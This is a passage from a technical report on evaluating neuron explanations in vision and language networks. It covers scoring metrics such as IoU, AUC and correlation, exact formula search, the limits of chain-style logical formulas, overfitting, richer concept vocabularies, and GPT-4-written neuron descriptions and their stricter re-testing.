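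This check is useful but weak. The test assumes that someone chose the formula before looking at the activations, but the search picks the best-scoring formula from many. With 50,000 images, even a slight tendency to fire more for a concept can also be statistically significant. A small p-value is evidence that the formula has some connection with the neuron, but it doesn't show that the formula explains much of the firing.

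A high AUC can be misleading in a similar way when the concept is rare. The validation set that Bykov and colleagues use has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. If a neuron has an AUC of 0.98 for one class, an image of that class is outranked, on average, by 2% of the 49,950 other images, or about 1,000. The class would then account for very little of the neuron's strongest firing.

INVERT tends to return narrow explanations. Bykov and colleagues tested 50 neurons in each of four networks and found that the highest AUCs generally come from a single class. When they required the formula to be true of at least 0.2%, 0.5% or 1% of images, the explanations became broader and the AUCs fell. Longer formulas partly reversed this drop.

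Another test of INVERT used output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each one stands for a class. In three image classifiers, INVERT found the right label for 73% to 87% of these neurons, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. The comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage because it is designed for neurons with a value at every image position, while these output neurons have one value per image. The masks were also rough, made from bounding boxes. In two networks that label pixels, both methods were right at least 95% of the time.

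### Testing a description on generated images

All of these scores need a dataset with labels for the concepts in the formula. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, avoid this by giving the description to a text-to-image model:

1. Generate a set of images from the description.
2. Run the network on these images and on a control set of ordinary photographs, and record the neuron's average activation on each image.
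3. Compare the two groups by AUC, and by the difference between their mean activations divided by the standard deviation of the control group (the mean activation difference, or MAD).

Kopf and colleagues checked the procedure on 50 output neurons in each of four networks. Correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random class names. The procedure can therefore distinguish correct labels from random ones, at least for neurons that detect nameable objects.

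They then compared three methods for describing neurons near the end of six networks. INVERT, limited to one concept, scored average AUCs of 0.73 to 0.96. CLIP-Dissect, which matches images to words with a separate vision-language model, scored 0.78 to 0.95. MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions, scored only 0.44 to 0.65. All three methods generally score lower in earlier layers.

A low score here doesn't always mean a bad description. MILAN often gives phrases such as "white areas", and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that an image generator can struggle to draw something so abstract. It might also struggle to draw the vertical rails that neuron 102 seems to detect. Neurons in earlier layers respond to simpler patterns that are hard to put into words, so their low scores could come from the neurons, the descriptions or the generator.

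A high score can also mislead. Suppose a neuron fires for all cats and the description is "black cat". The generator draws black cats, the neuron fires strongly for them, and the description scores very well. The procedure tests the neuron on other cats only if a few happen to appear among the control photographs.

### Which scores pass a basic test?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng examined this problem systematically. In their example, they test a neuron that fires for pets on six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

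| Description | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" has the same coverage as "animal", which is too broad, and the same detection accuracy as "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. IoU is the only one of the three scores that is highest for "pet" alone.

They turned this idea into two tests, which both damage the best available label for a neuron. In the missing labels test, they delete a random half of the places where the label is true. In the extra labels test, they mark random new places as true until the label is true in twice as many places. A good score should fall in both cases. They ran the tests on real vision and language neurons and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of neurons every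 time.

Of the 18 scores, five pass: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which combines coverage and detection accuracy over a range of cutoffs. The table gives the results for real neurons. Its last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons with known labels. It shows how reliably each score ranks correct labels above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect.

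| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when there are extra labels | Picks out correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Detection accuracy | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC, as in INVERT and CoSy | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| MAD | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |

AUC and MAD fail because most concepts are rare. If half the dog pictures lose their label, the other half still rank above nearly all the other pictures. The unlabelled dogs are added to a group so large that they barely change its ranking or average. CoSy depends on this tolerance, because its control photographs may include unlabelled examples of the concept. As Oikarinen and colleagues explain, a score that barely changes when labels are missing also fails to penalize descriptions that are too narrow.

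Passing the tests is a minimum requirement. IoU passes them, but that doesn't validate its score for neuron 473. The tests compare a good label with a damaged one for the same neuron, so they support using IoU to choose between formulas for one neuron, but not to compare neurons that fire at very different rates. The extra labels test doubles the number of inputs a label is true of, so it can't be run on a label that is already true of more than half of them.

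Correlation handles differences in firing rate better. For two on/off masks it is

$$r = \frac{o - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}},$$

which is zero for an unrelated formula, whatever the firing rate. It also works with the neuron's original activations, so nobody has to choose a threshold. (Researchers use it for worded descriptions too, by comparing real activations with ones that a language model predicts.) But the sample matters. When Oikarinen and colleagues drew half the inputs from the neuron's very highest activations, correlation failed the extra labels test.

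### What to report

La Rosa and colleagues recommend publishing several scores together, since each misses something. For a formula and an on/off neuron, readers can calculate the other scores from three numbers: the IoU, the neuron's firing rate $p$, and the share of places where the formula is true, $q$. These give the overlap, $o = \text{IoU} \times (p + q) / (1 + \text{IoU})$, which readers can use to work out activation coverage, detection accuracy, the correlation between the masks, and what an unrelated formula would have scored. In the vision setting the firing rate is always 0.5%, so papers need to report only one more number per neuron.

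The correlation with the original activations is worth adding, because the masks don't record how strongly the neuron fires. Oikarinen and colleagues also say that an explanation should be scored on separate data from the data used to find it. This matters most for long formulas, which can more easily fit chance patterns.

Neuron 473, a language neuron with an IoU of 0.586, may be less well explained than an image neuron with an IoU of 0.08. If neuron 473's formula is true of 90% of pairs, the correlation between the neuron's mask and the formula's mask could be anywhere from zero to about 0.35, depending on how often the neuron fires. The correlation is about 0.16 for an image neuron with the average coverage and detection accuracy that La Rosa and colleagues report.

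## Would a better search or a longer formula close the gap?

A low score might only mean that beam search missed a good formula. La Rosa and Gilpin tested this on image classifiers with an algorithm that always finds the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU.

### How to find the best formula without checking them all

For each partly built formula, the algorithm computes an optimistic limit, which the formula's IoU can't exceed whatever concepts the search adds, and a pessimistic limit, which it can't fall below. If one formula's optimistic limit is lower than another's pessimistic limit, the algorithm can discard the first formula and every formula that would be built from it.

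To get these limits, La Rosa and Gilpin count a formula's hits, meaning places where it is true and the neuron fires, and its extras, where it is true and the neuron is off. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{places where the neuron fires} + \text{extras}}.$$

They count places with only one label separately from places with several. Two concepts can't overlap at a place with one label, so joining them with OR simply adds their counts there. At places with several labels they may overlap, and the counts alone don't show by how much. The slides for La Rosa and Gilpin's conference talk give this example:

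| | dog | white | dog OR white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, one label | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extras, one label | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hits, several labels | 2 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Extras, several labels | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |

Suppose the neuron fires at six places, five of which have several labels. The IoU of "dog OR white" is then between 3/(6 + 4), or 0.30, and 5/(6 + 3), or 0.56. If another formula is certain to reach 0.60, there is no need to compute the exact score of this one.

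A formula that can still grow needs a looser optimistic limit. For each image, the algorithm adds the most hits that the remaining concepts could possibly contribute, and assumes as few extras as possible. Real formulas are rarely that lucky, but the limit is never too low. The search then goes like this:

1. Compute both limits for the formulas that start from each concept, and discard the hopeless ones.
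2. Take the formula with the highest optimistic limit. If that limit is a rough one, based on totals for the whole dataset, recompute it image by image and put the formula back in the queue.
3. If the formula can still grow, join it to every concept with OR, AND and AND NOT, and give each new formula rough limits. If it is finished, compute its exact IoU.
4. Whenever the highest guaranteed IoU rises, discard every formula whose optimistic limit is below it. Stop when the queue is empty.

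On a ResNet-18 with the full Broden list of 1,198 concepts, La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm takes about 96 minutes per neuron, slightly less than ordinary beam search. They estimate that scoring every formula would take 400 million hours. The algorithm computes limits for about 128 million formulas per neuron, but exact scores for only 47 on average.

### The best formulas are barely better

The table compares the best three-concept formulas with the ones that beam search finds. The two IoU columns average over only the neurons for which the searches returned different formulas.

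| Network | Neurons with a different formula | IoU, beam search | IoU, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The slides give 26% for a fourth network, EfficientViT. These percentages make beam search look worse than it is, because some of the differing formulas have equal scores (27% of them in DenseNet). Averaged over all the neurons in a layer, including those where the searches agree, the gain in IoU is less than 0.001 in each of the three networks. By comparison, going from one concept to three raised the average IoU by 0.025 for the 40 neurons that Mu and Andreas printed. The beam here was five formulas wide, half the width that Mu and Andreas used, so their search may come even closer to the best score.

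A better search can change a formula's wording much more than its score. For neuron 41 of the ResNet, beam search returns "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat", which has an IoU of 0.0687. The best formula is "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", which has an IoU of 0.0691. A slightly different set of images could easily reverse their order. When very different formulas nearly tie, the exact wording of the best one is weak evidence about what the neuron detects. The best formula is the ground truth only for one search problem on one dataset, though La Rosa and Gilpin describe it as the ground truth that earlier searches approximate.

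Even formulas with identical masks can suggest different things about a neuron. "(Ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" seems to describe a neuron that ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms to test this. The best formula for the same neuron, "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", excludes only flowers in dining rooms, which do appear in the dataset.

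So beam search doesn't explain the low scores of image neurons, at least for formulas with three concepts. It could do worse with ten, since an early mistake can affect more later steps, but the number of formulas grows exponentially with length, and La Rosa and Gilpin stop at three. They also don't test language networks. Their algorithm slows down when few places have exactly one label, and they give Mu and Andreas's sentence pairs as an example. It is therefore still unknown whether beam search misses formulas in the language network, as the NeurIPS reviewer worried.

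La Rosa and Gilpin suggest two reasons why even the best formula might score below the usual cutoff of 0.04. The neuron's firing may be unspecialised, so that it carries little information about any concept, or it may follow a more complex pattern that the allowed formulas can't match. They suspect that capturing such complex patterns would take both longer formulas and a change to how the search builds them.

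### Rules that no chain can match

These searches build a formula by adding one concept at a time, and this report calls such a formula a chain. One value of the last concept in a chain always determines the output, regardless of the other concepts. A chain ending in "OR C" is true whenever C is true, one ending in "AND C" is false whenever C is false, and one ending in "AND NOT C" is false whenever C is true.

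This rules out some very simple patterns, such as "at least two of A, B and C". Suppose every combination of concepts occurs somewhere in the data. If A is true, the output still depends on whether at least one of B and C is true, and if A is false, it depends on whether both are. So neither value of A settles the output, and the same holds for B and C because the rule treats all three alike. No other concept can settle it either, because the rule depends only on A, B and C. No concept can come last, so no chain matches the rule, however long it is and however often it repeats a concept.

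Yet a single neuron can compute this rule easily. Give A, B and C the value 1 when they are true and 0 when they are false, and let the neuron's activation be

$$A + B + C - 1.5.$$

A neuron with weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5 fires exactly when at least two of its three input concepts are true. The weighted sum plus the bias is then 0.5 or 1.5, and it is negative otherwise.

If all eight combinations of A, B and C are equally common, the best chain is "(B AND C) OR A". It is true in the four cases where the neuron fires and in one more, where only A is true, so its IoU is 4/5, or 0.8. No chain can score higher, because a formula that doesn't match the rule exactly either misses at least one of the four cases, which limits its IoU to 3/4, or includes at least one extra case, which limits it to 4/5.

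The same argument covers any "at least M of N" rule, unless M is 1 or N, when the rule is an OR or an AND of all the concepts. Unequal weights can turn a rule into a chain. If A's weight in the example doubles to 2, the neuron computes exactly "(B AND C) OR A".

Mathematicians have studied chains under other names. Jarrah, Raposa and Laubenbacher, in *Nested Canalyzing, Unate Cascade, and Polynomial Functions*, show that a family of rules used to model gene regulation is the same as a family that engineers use to design circuits. Both consist of chains that use each concept once. (Repeating a concept in a chain adds nothing. Its last appearance settles the output for one of its values, so its earlier appearances matter only for the other value, where they are constants.)

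Jarrah and colleagues also cite a proof that these chains are exactly the threshold rules that one can write using each concept once. A neuron can compute a threshold rule by adding up weighted inputs and comparing the total with a cutoff. A single neuron can therefore compute any chain, but it can also compute many rules that aren't chains.

Jarrah and colleagues give the number of chains for up to eight concepts. There are $2^{2^n}$ possible on/off rules over $n$ concepts. The last two columns of the table include only the rules that depend on all $n$ concepts.

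| Concepts | Chains | All rules that use every concept | Share that are chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| 3 | 64 | 218 | 29% |
| 4 | 736 | 64,594 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10,624 | 4.3 billion | 0.0002% |

Using only OR, AND and AND NOT, and each concept once, the search can build 4 of the 8 chains with two concepts and 23 of the 64 with three. For example, it can't build "C AND (NOT A OR NOT B)", because the part in brackets is true when A and B are both false, and no formula the search builds from A and B is true then. Some other rules are partly chains. *Stratification and enumeration of Boolean functions by canalizing depth* (2015) measures this by a rule's depth, which is the number of concepts that can settle the output one after another. A chain of five concepts has a depth of five, and "at least two of three" has a depth of zero.

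These shares don't show how much the chain limit worsens explanations of real neurons, because a network probably doesn't use most of the 4.3 billion rules. The effect depends on how often concepts overlap. If they never do, AND gives an empty mask and AND NOT removes nothing, so every useful formula is an OR of concepts, which is a chain. Image labels overlap only moderately, since a pixel typically shows one scene, one object, and perhaps one part and one colour. Dozens of word and grammar concepts can be true of one sentence pair, so the chain limit probably matters more for the language network.

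A direct test would let the search also join concepts with "at least M of N", then compare the same neurons' scores with and without it. La Rosa and Gilpin list removing the one-concept-at-a-time rule as future work.

### Threshold rules get long without a word for them

Without the chain limit, a formula can express any rule, but some rules need long formulas. "At least two of three" becomes "(A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C)". Written the same way, as an OR of ANDs, "at least five of ten" needs 252 ANDs of five concepts each, or 1,260 concept mentions in all.

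None of the 252 ANDs can be left out. Wherever exactly five of the ten concepts are true, some AND in the formula must be true. That AND must include all five concepts, because if it omitted one, it would stay true when that concept was switched off and only four remained. It can't require a sixth, because no sixth concept is true there. So each group of five needs its own AND, and there are 252 ways to choose five concepts from ten. Other arrangements of brackets can be shorter, but the OR of ANDs shows that formula length can be a very poor measure of how simple an idea is.

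Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, make "at least M of N" the basic form of their explanations. Their rules predict whether a neuron is on from which of its inputs are on, so they describe a neuron in terms of the layer before it instead of human concepts. To choose a rule $R$, they minimise

$$\text{error}(R) + \beta \times \text{complexity}(R),$$

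where the error is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the neuron disagree. The complexity is the logarithm of the rule's length as an OR of ANDs, scaled so that the longest possible rule scores 1. A larger $\beta$ favours simpler rules.

They illustrate this with a neuron in the first layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothing. With a small $\beta$, the best rule is "at least 5 of 13", with an error of 0.025%. Larger values of $\beta$ give "at least 3 of 4", with an error of 0.043%, and then a single input, with an error of 0.13%. The small loss of accuracy makes the rule much simpler. Written as ORs of ANDs, the three rules have lengths of 6,435, 12 and 1.

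Odense and d'Avila Garcez find that a network's internal layers often have no rule that is both simple and accurate, although rules using as few as three of 128 units often predict the final classification layer with over 99% accuracy. They conclude that rules may never work as a general explanation of a network's internal logic.

These failures count against the idea that a better form of rule would close the gap. Missing human concepts can't explain them, because the rules refer to the neuron's own inputs. But the rules treat every input as on or off and give each one the same weight, unlike a weighted sum. Their error measure also counts cases where both the rule and the neuron are off as successes, so a low error is weak evidence that the rule fits a neuron that seldom fires.

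### Why longer formulas score higher

A low IoU is surprisingly easy to raise by adding concepts. Suppose a neuron and its formula have $i$ hits and a union of $u$ places. Joining another concept with OR makes the formula true at some new places. The neuron fires at $h$ of these and is off at $m$. The new score is

$$\frac{i + h}{u + m},$$

which is higher than $i/u$ exactly when $h/m$ is higher than $i/u$. In other words, a concept helps if it adds more hits per extra than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.1, one hit for every ten extras is the break-even point, so the neuron has to fire at just over 9% of the new places.

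For an image neuron that fires on 0.5% of pixels, 9% is eighteen times its usual rate. But some scene labels apply to only a few images, and a neuron tends to fire over a whole patch at once. If a label covers five images of the same size and the neuron fires over half of one of them, it fires on 10% of the label's pixels, so that one patch is enough to add the label to the formula.

Language neurons are even easier to fit by chance. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 of 10,000 sentence pairs, and its formula is true of 680 pairs, including 180 on which the neuron fires. The IoU is 180/1,500, or 0.12. Adding a word to the formula raises the score if the neuron fires on at least about 11% of the pairs the word adds, and the neuron already fires on 10% of all pairs. An unrelated word that adds ten pairs has about a one in four chance of raising the score.

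The search also picks the best of thousands of words. Among 2,000 unrelated words that each add ten pairs, there should be about three for which the neuron fires on at least half of the added pairs by luck alone. Adding any one of these words to the formula would raise the IoU from 0.120 to about 0.123. Small gains like this could add up as the formula gets longer, which might partly explain why scores in the language network are still rising past 30 concepts.

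The uniqueness of long formulas also fits this explanation. Mu and Andreas report that in the language network, the share of formulas belonging to a single neuron rises from 39% with one concept to 86% with three, 96% with five and 100% with ten. Concepts that fit accidents of the dataset would produce this pattern, because the accidents differ from neuron to neuron.

### What fresh data would show

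One test is to search for formulas on half of the data and score them on the other half. If the concepts added later describe the neuron's real behaviour, the score on the second half should keep rising as formulas get longer. If they only fit chance patterns in the first half, the score should level off or fall.

How clearly the score falls on fresh data would depend on the neuron. An accidental concept is unrelated to the neuron on fresh data, so the neuron fires at about its usual rate when the concept is present. For an image neuron that rate is 0.5%, far below the 9% break-even point, so each accidental concept would lower the score. For the language neuron in the example, the usual rate is almost at the break-even point, so the curve would only flatten. A flat curve on fresh data would still be strong evidence of overfitting if the curve on the original data kept rising.

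Another check, which needs no second dataset, is to shuffle a neuron's activation maps between images and run the same search. Any score it finds then comes from chance or from very broad formulas. Shuffling whole maps instead of single pixels keeps the patches intact, which matters because the patches make lucky matches more likely. Subtracting the shuffled score from the original score at each formula length would show more fairly what the extra concepts add.

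Mu and Andreas offer some indirect evidence. Image neurons with a higher IoU tend to be active when the network classifies more accurately, and this correlation gets stronger as formulas get longer, reaching 0.31 with ten concepts. Overfitting alone would more likely weaken it, so at least some of the later concepts probably capture something real. In the language network, the correlation is negative, at −0.60 with three concepts, and it weakens as formulas get longer. Mu and Andreas attribute this to neurons with very simple rules relying on shortcuts, but accidental concepts would also weaken the correlation.

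### How long should a formula be?

Description length gives a principled way to judge a formula. To send a neuron's on/off mask to someone who already has the dataset and its labels, you could send the whole mask, or you could send a formula plus corrections for the places where it is wrong. A formula is worth using if the formula and its corrections together are shorter than the mask, and the best formula is the one that makes this total shortest.

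Let $N$ be the number of places in the dataset, $p$ the neuron's firing rate, $q$ the share of places where the formula is true, and $o$ the share where both are on. The message length in bits is about

$$L = L_{\text{formula}} + N\left[\,q\,H\!\left(\frac{o}{q}\right) + (1-q)\,H\!\left(\frac{p-o}{1-q}\right)\right],$$

where $H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ is the average number of bits needed to record whether something with probability $x$ happened. The two terms in the brackets cover the places where the formula is true and where it is false. If knowing the formula makes the neuron's firing more predictable in either group, the corrections get shorter.

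Each concept added to a formula makes the formula's description longer. With 1,105 image concepts and three connectives, specifying the next concept and its connective takes $\log_2(3 \times 1{,}105)$, or 11.7 bits. The language network has about 4,100 concepts, so each addition takes 13.6 bits. Odense and d'Avila Garcez make the same kind of trade-off between fit and brevity, but measuring both in bits removes the need to choose a $\beta$.

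For the language neuron above, suppose a new word adds ten pairs to the formula and the neuron fires on five of them. The word raises the IoU but shortens the corrections by only 6.4 bits. Adding it to the formula takes 13.6 bits, so the total description gets longer. The word would shorten the description only if the neuron fired on at least nine of the ten pairs, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

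The measure also shows roughly how much a formula leaves unexplained. For an image neuron whose three-concept formula has average activation coverage (0.15) and detection accuracy (0.18), knowing the formula saves only about 7% of the bits needed to record when the neuron fires. For neuron 473 in the language network, the saving is between 0 and 12% if its formula is true of 90% of sentence pairs.

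Neighbouring pixels in an image are not independent, and the network computes one activation for a whole block of them. Counting each pixel separately would therefore greatly overstate how much information the corrections require, and would justify almost any formula. It would be better to count positions in the original activation map, or even whole images.

The number of bits a formula takes also depends on the concept list. The ten-concept formula for neuron 106, which seems to fire for sports fields, takes about 115 bits, mostly to name different kinds of fields and courts. A single label for sports fields would take about 10 bits.

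## Would a richer vocabulary explain the rest?

Even a perfect search can only choose among concepts that someone has labelled. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so no formula can include that concept, however long it is. The connectives also limit what formulas can describe, because AND, OR and NOT combine labels at one pixel at a time. So a neuron could fire for something people could easily describe and still get a poor formula.

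Researchers have tried adding connectives, adding concepts, and replacing formulas with ordinary phrases. Each change captures some firing that the original formulas miss, but none has yet captured most of what a typical neuron does.

### Connectives for position

Each pixel in Broden has at most one object label, so "chair AND table" is never true. A neuron that fires for chairs beside tables therefore can't get an accurate formula, even though both words are in the vocabulary. One extension of Mu and Andreas's method adds three connectives for cases like this. It treats each image as a 7 × 7 grid of cells, the resolution of the layer's activations.

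| Connective | When it is true of a cell |
|---|---|
| A WITH B | A is true of the cell, and B is true somewhere in the same image |
| A CLOSE TO B | A is true of the cell, and B is true within about two cells of it |
| EXPAND(A) | A is true of the cell, or of at least three of its neighbours |

EXPAND is meant for neurons whose firing spills over the edge of an object, and it doesn't count towards a formula's length.

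On the 512 image neurons that Mu and Andreas studied, formulas with the new connectives score higher than those without them, but still poorly. The researcher who added the connectives also found that scene labels, which cover a whole image, make up 58% of the concepts in the original three-concept formulas. This is a weakness because neurons with these formulas mostly fire on small parts of an image, as other neurons do, and a scene label can pick out the right photographs without indicating where in them the neuron fires. With the new connectives, the share of scene labels falls to 42%.

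A modified IoU discourages scene labels more directly. Before dividing by the union, it subtracts three quarters of the overlap expected if the formula's cells were scattered at random within each image. Suppose a neuron fires on 14 of an image's 49 cells and a formula is true of 21. Random scattering would give an average overlap of 14 × 21/49, or 6 cells. If the real overlap is 7 cells, subtracting three quarters of 6 leaves 2.5. The researcher then rescales the result so that the best possible score is 1. When the search maximises this score, scene labels make up only 14% of the concepts, even without the new connectives.

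### What people can predict

The remaining errors may arise because neurons combine familiar concepts in ways that none of the connectives express, or because they fire for things that Broden doesn't label, such as the edges of objects. To find out, the researcher asked two people to do the same task as the algorithm. Each person spent 40 minutes studying images that showed where a neuron fired, then marked the cells where they expected it to fire on 60 new images. Between them they covered four neurons, using only images on which the neuron fires somewhere.

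The people scored higher than the formulas on all four neurons, by about 27% on average. Their descriptions are evidence for both explanations. The phrase "rectangles on the face of things" would need labels for shapes, and "the front left pocket of a pool table" would need a connective for left and right. Neuron 353 seemed to fire for places to sit within reach of a table or another surface. Broden labels chairs and tables, but objects two cells apart in a photograph may not be within reach of each other in the room. The search used neither WITH nor CLOSE TO for this neuron.

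A gain of 27% is small for people who could use any idea they liked. On images of this kind, the formulas average 0.158 on the modified score, so if the four neurons were typical, the people would have reached about 0.20. This suggests that much of the firing is hard for people to predict, not just hard to write as a formula. But two people and four neurons are a very small sample, and longer training might have helped. The score is also strict, because a drawn cell right next to the firing counts as a complete miss.

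### Masks for any concept

Labelling images by hand is slow, which is why researchers keep using the same few concept lists. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin get the masks from an open-vocabulary segmentation model instead. This is a network that marks out the parts of an image that match a given phrase, even if the phrase wasn't among its training labels. Their procedure has four steps:

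1. The user writes one or more lists of concepts, such as a list of objects and a list of colours.
2. For each list, the segmentation model gives every pixel the concept that fits it best, which produces a mask for each concept.
3. A beam search looks for the formula of up to three concepts whose mask best matches the neuron's.
4. The user can inspect the result, change the lists and run the search again.

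They divide each neuron's activations into five ranges and find a formula for each range. The table gives average scores for the highest range. The scene classifier is a ResNet-18 with 512 neurons, and the bird species classifier is a ResNet-50 with 2,048 neurons.

| Network | Probing images | Source of masks | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classifier | Scenes (ADE20k) | People | 0.070 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
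| Scene classifier | Scenes (ADE20k) | Open-vocabulary model | 0.079 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Bird classifier | Birds | Model with a fixed list | 0.029 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Bird classifier | Birds | Open-vocabulary model | 0.077 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The first two rows compare human labels with labels from a model. Both use ADE20k's own list of concepts, so they don't test a richer vocabulary. The similar scores suggest that model-made masks are good enough for this purpose, which makes it practical to try new concepts.

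The bird classifier is a better test of vocabulary. The fixed list comes from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday things. The list includes "bird" but is too general for this task. Formulas using such broad concepts cover 67% of the neurons' strongest firing, but the neurons fire that strongly on only 3% of the area where the formulas are true. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore wrote lists that include bird species, colours, shapes and body parts. With these lists, detection accuracy roughly quadruples and IoU more than doubles.

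Even so, 81% of the strongest firing falls outside the formulas. Segmentation errors or the limit of three concepts could explain some of this. But the network's neurons are clearly not easy to describe, even with words for the things it was trained to distinguish.

### When the masks disagree

On ADE20k, the formulas from human labels and from model labels share more than 80% of their concepts in the three lowest activation ranges, but only 56% in the highest. Many of the differences are minor. For example, one neuron gets "CD player" from human labels and "video player" from the model, which probably refer to the same kind of object. Other differences are mistakes, such as the segmentation model often labeling vertical tanks as arcade machines.

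For about 19% of the concepts, the two versions rarely or never occur in the same images. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute these cases to the limits of the concept list. In their example, the two formulas lead to different images that share a visual pattern, and the list has no word for the pattern. The vertical rails pose the same problem. Adding "vertical rails" to the list might not solve it, because segmentation models still handle patterns less well than objects.

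Missing objects are easier to add. Neuron 1 seemed to respond to shops or shop windows, but neither was on the list, and its formula consisted of trade names and brands, with an IoU of 0.093. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the new formula included some of them and had a higher IoU. They point out that the user changes the list and not the explanation, so the search can still reject a bad suggestion. This safeguard helps, but the user gets ideas for new concepts from the same images used to score the new formula. Scoring it on new images would show how much of the improvement is real.

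A larger list of concepts also gives the search more chances to fit coincidences in the dataset. But it increases a formula's description length only slightly, because doubling the number of concepts adds one bit for each concept in the formula.

La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate explanations from 1 to 5. For the scene classifier, explanations from human labels and from the open vocabulary both scored 3.53 on whether their concepts appear where the neuron fires. For the bird classifier, the fixed list scored higher than the open vocabulary on this question (3.83 against 3.32), but a concept as general as "bird" is correct for any photograph of a bird. People rated the open-vocabulary concepts much more relevant to telling species apart (4.30 against 2.59). As with the earlier ratings of Network Dissection, people judged only places where the neuron fires.

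### Pool tables in a bird classifier

Before La Rosa and Gilpin had masks for bird photographs, they probed the bird classifier with scenes from ADE20k, which already have labels. Some neurons appeared to detect pool tables (IoU 0.328) or cars (IoU 0.22). These scores are several times the average for formulas found on bird photographs. But nobody trained the classifier to recognise either object, and neither is relevant to identifying birds.

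The pool table formula is correct in that the neuron fires on many pool tables in those scenes, but it doesn't describe what the neuron contributes when the network processes an image of a bird. Bird images are a better probe for learning how the network identifies species, though the pool tables may be useful evidence of how it behaves on unfamiliar images.

A formula therefore describes a neuron on a particular dataset, and a high score on one dataset may not hold on another. Adding concepts alone can't fix this, because even a list of every word in the dictionary would still have produced "pool table" for scenes full of pool tables.

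### Descriptions in ordinary language

Language models pose a harder vocabulary problem, because a neuron may respond to a topic, a tone or a fragment of spelling. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe neurons in free-form text instead of using a fixed list of concepts. They applied the method to GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has an activation at every token.

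1. **Explain.** GPT-4 sees passages in which the neuron is highly active, with the activation listed beside each token, and writes a short description.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then gets only the description and other passages, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The description can be any phrase, and no one needs to label the text in advance. Simulation uses the phrase to predict where the neuron fires and how strongly, and these predictions can be compared with the neuron's actual activations. Masks play the same role for a logical formula, but they predict only where the neuron fires.

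Most descriptions were poor. OpenAI's summary of the same title reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8. The average score is 0.151. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that a straight-line prediction accounts for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% and a score of 0.151 to about 2%.

Even descriptions in free wording therefore don't explain the typical GPT-2 neuron well. GPT-4 may have been a weak explainer, since OpenAI also found that people wrote better descriptions and that stronger models scored higher. But a better explainer can help only if a short description exists. OpenAI suggests that some neurons may respond to many unrelated things, or to a single thing that people have no word for.

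The descriptions also depend on which passages GPT-4 was shown. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that GPT-4 wrote them from the 20 passages, out of 50,000, with the highest activation. Random passages were less useful because most neurons fire rarely. The descriptions therefore mostly cover a neuron's strongest responses and, as with the bird classifier, may fail on other kinds of input. OpenAI warns that even a high-scoring description could do very poorly on unfamiliar text.

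### A stricter test of the best descriptions

A high simulation score can hide serious errors. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a description that says "2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half the years it names. But the score uses only ten passages, five with top activations and five random ones. If a share $s$ of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the random passages does is

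$$1 - (1-s)^5 \approx 5s.$$

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the error will show up only about 0.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the description can get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues looked for such errors directly. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 and ran two checks on each:

- They asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the description, put each into a sentence, and counted how often the neuron fired on them. This gives the detection accuracy.
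- They searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fires and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fits the description. This gives the activation coverage.

For these neurons, which are among the best-described 0.6% in the model, detection accuracy averaged 0.64 and coverage averaged 0.50. So the neurons stayed off for about a third of the phrases that should have activated them, and half of their firing was on text that the descriptions didn't cover.

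The individual errors are often strange. A neuron described as "days of the week" fires for Wednesday in one sentence but not for Thursday in another, and it also fires in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for "color-related words" responds to violet and pink but not to magenta.

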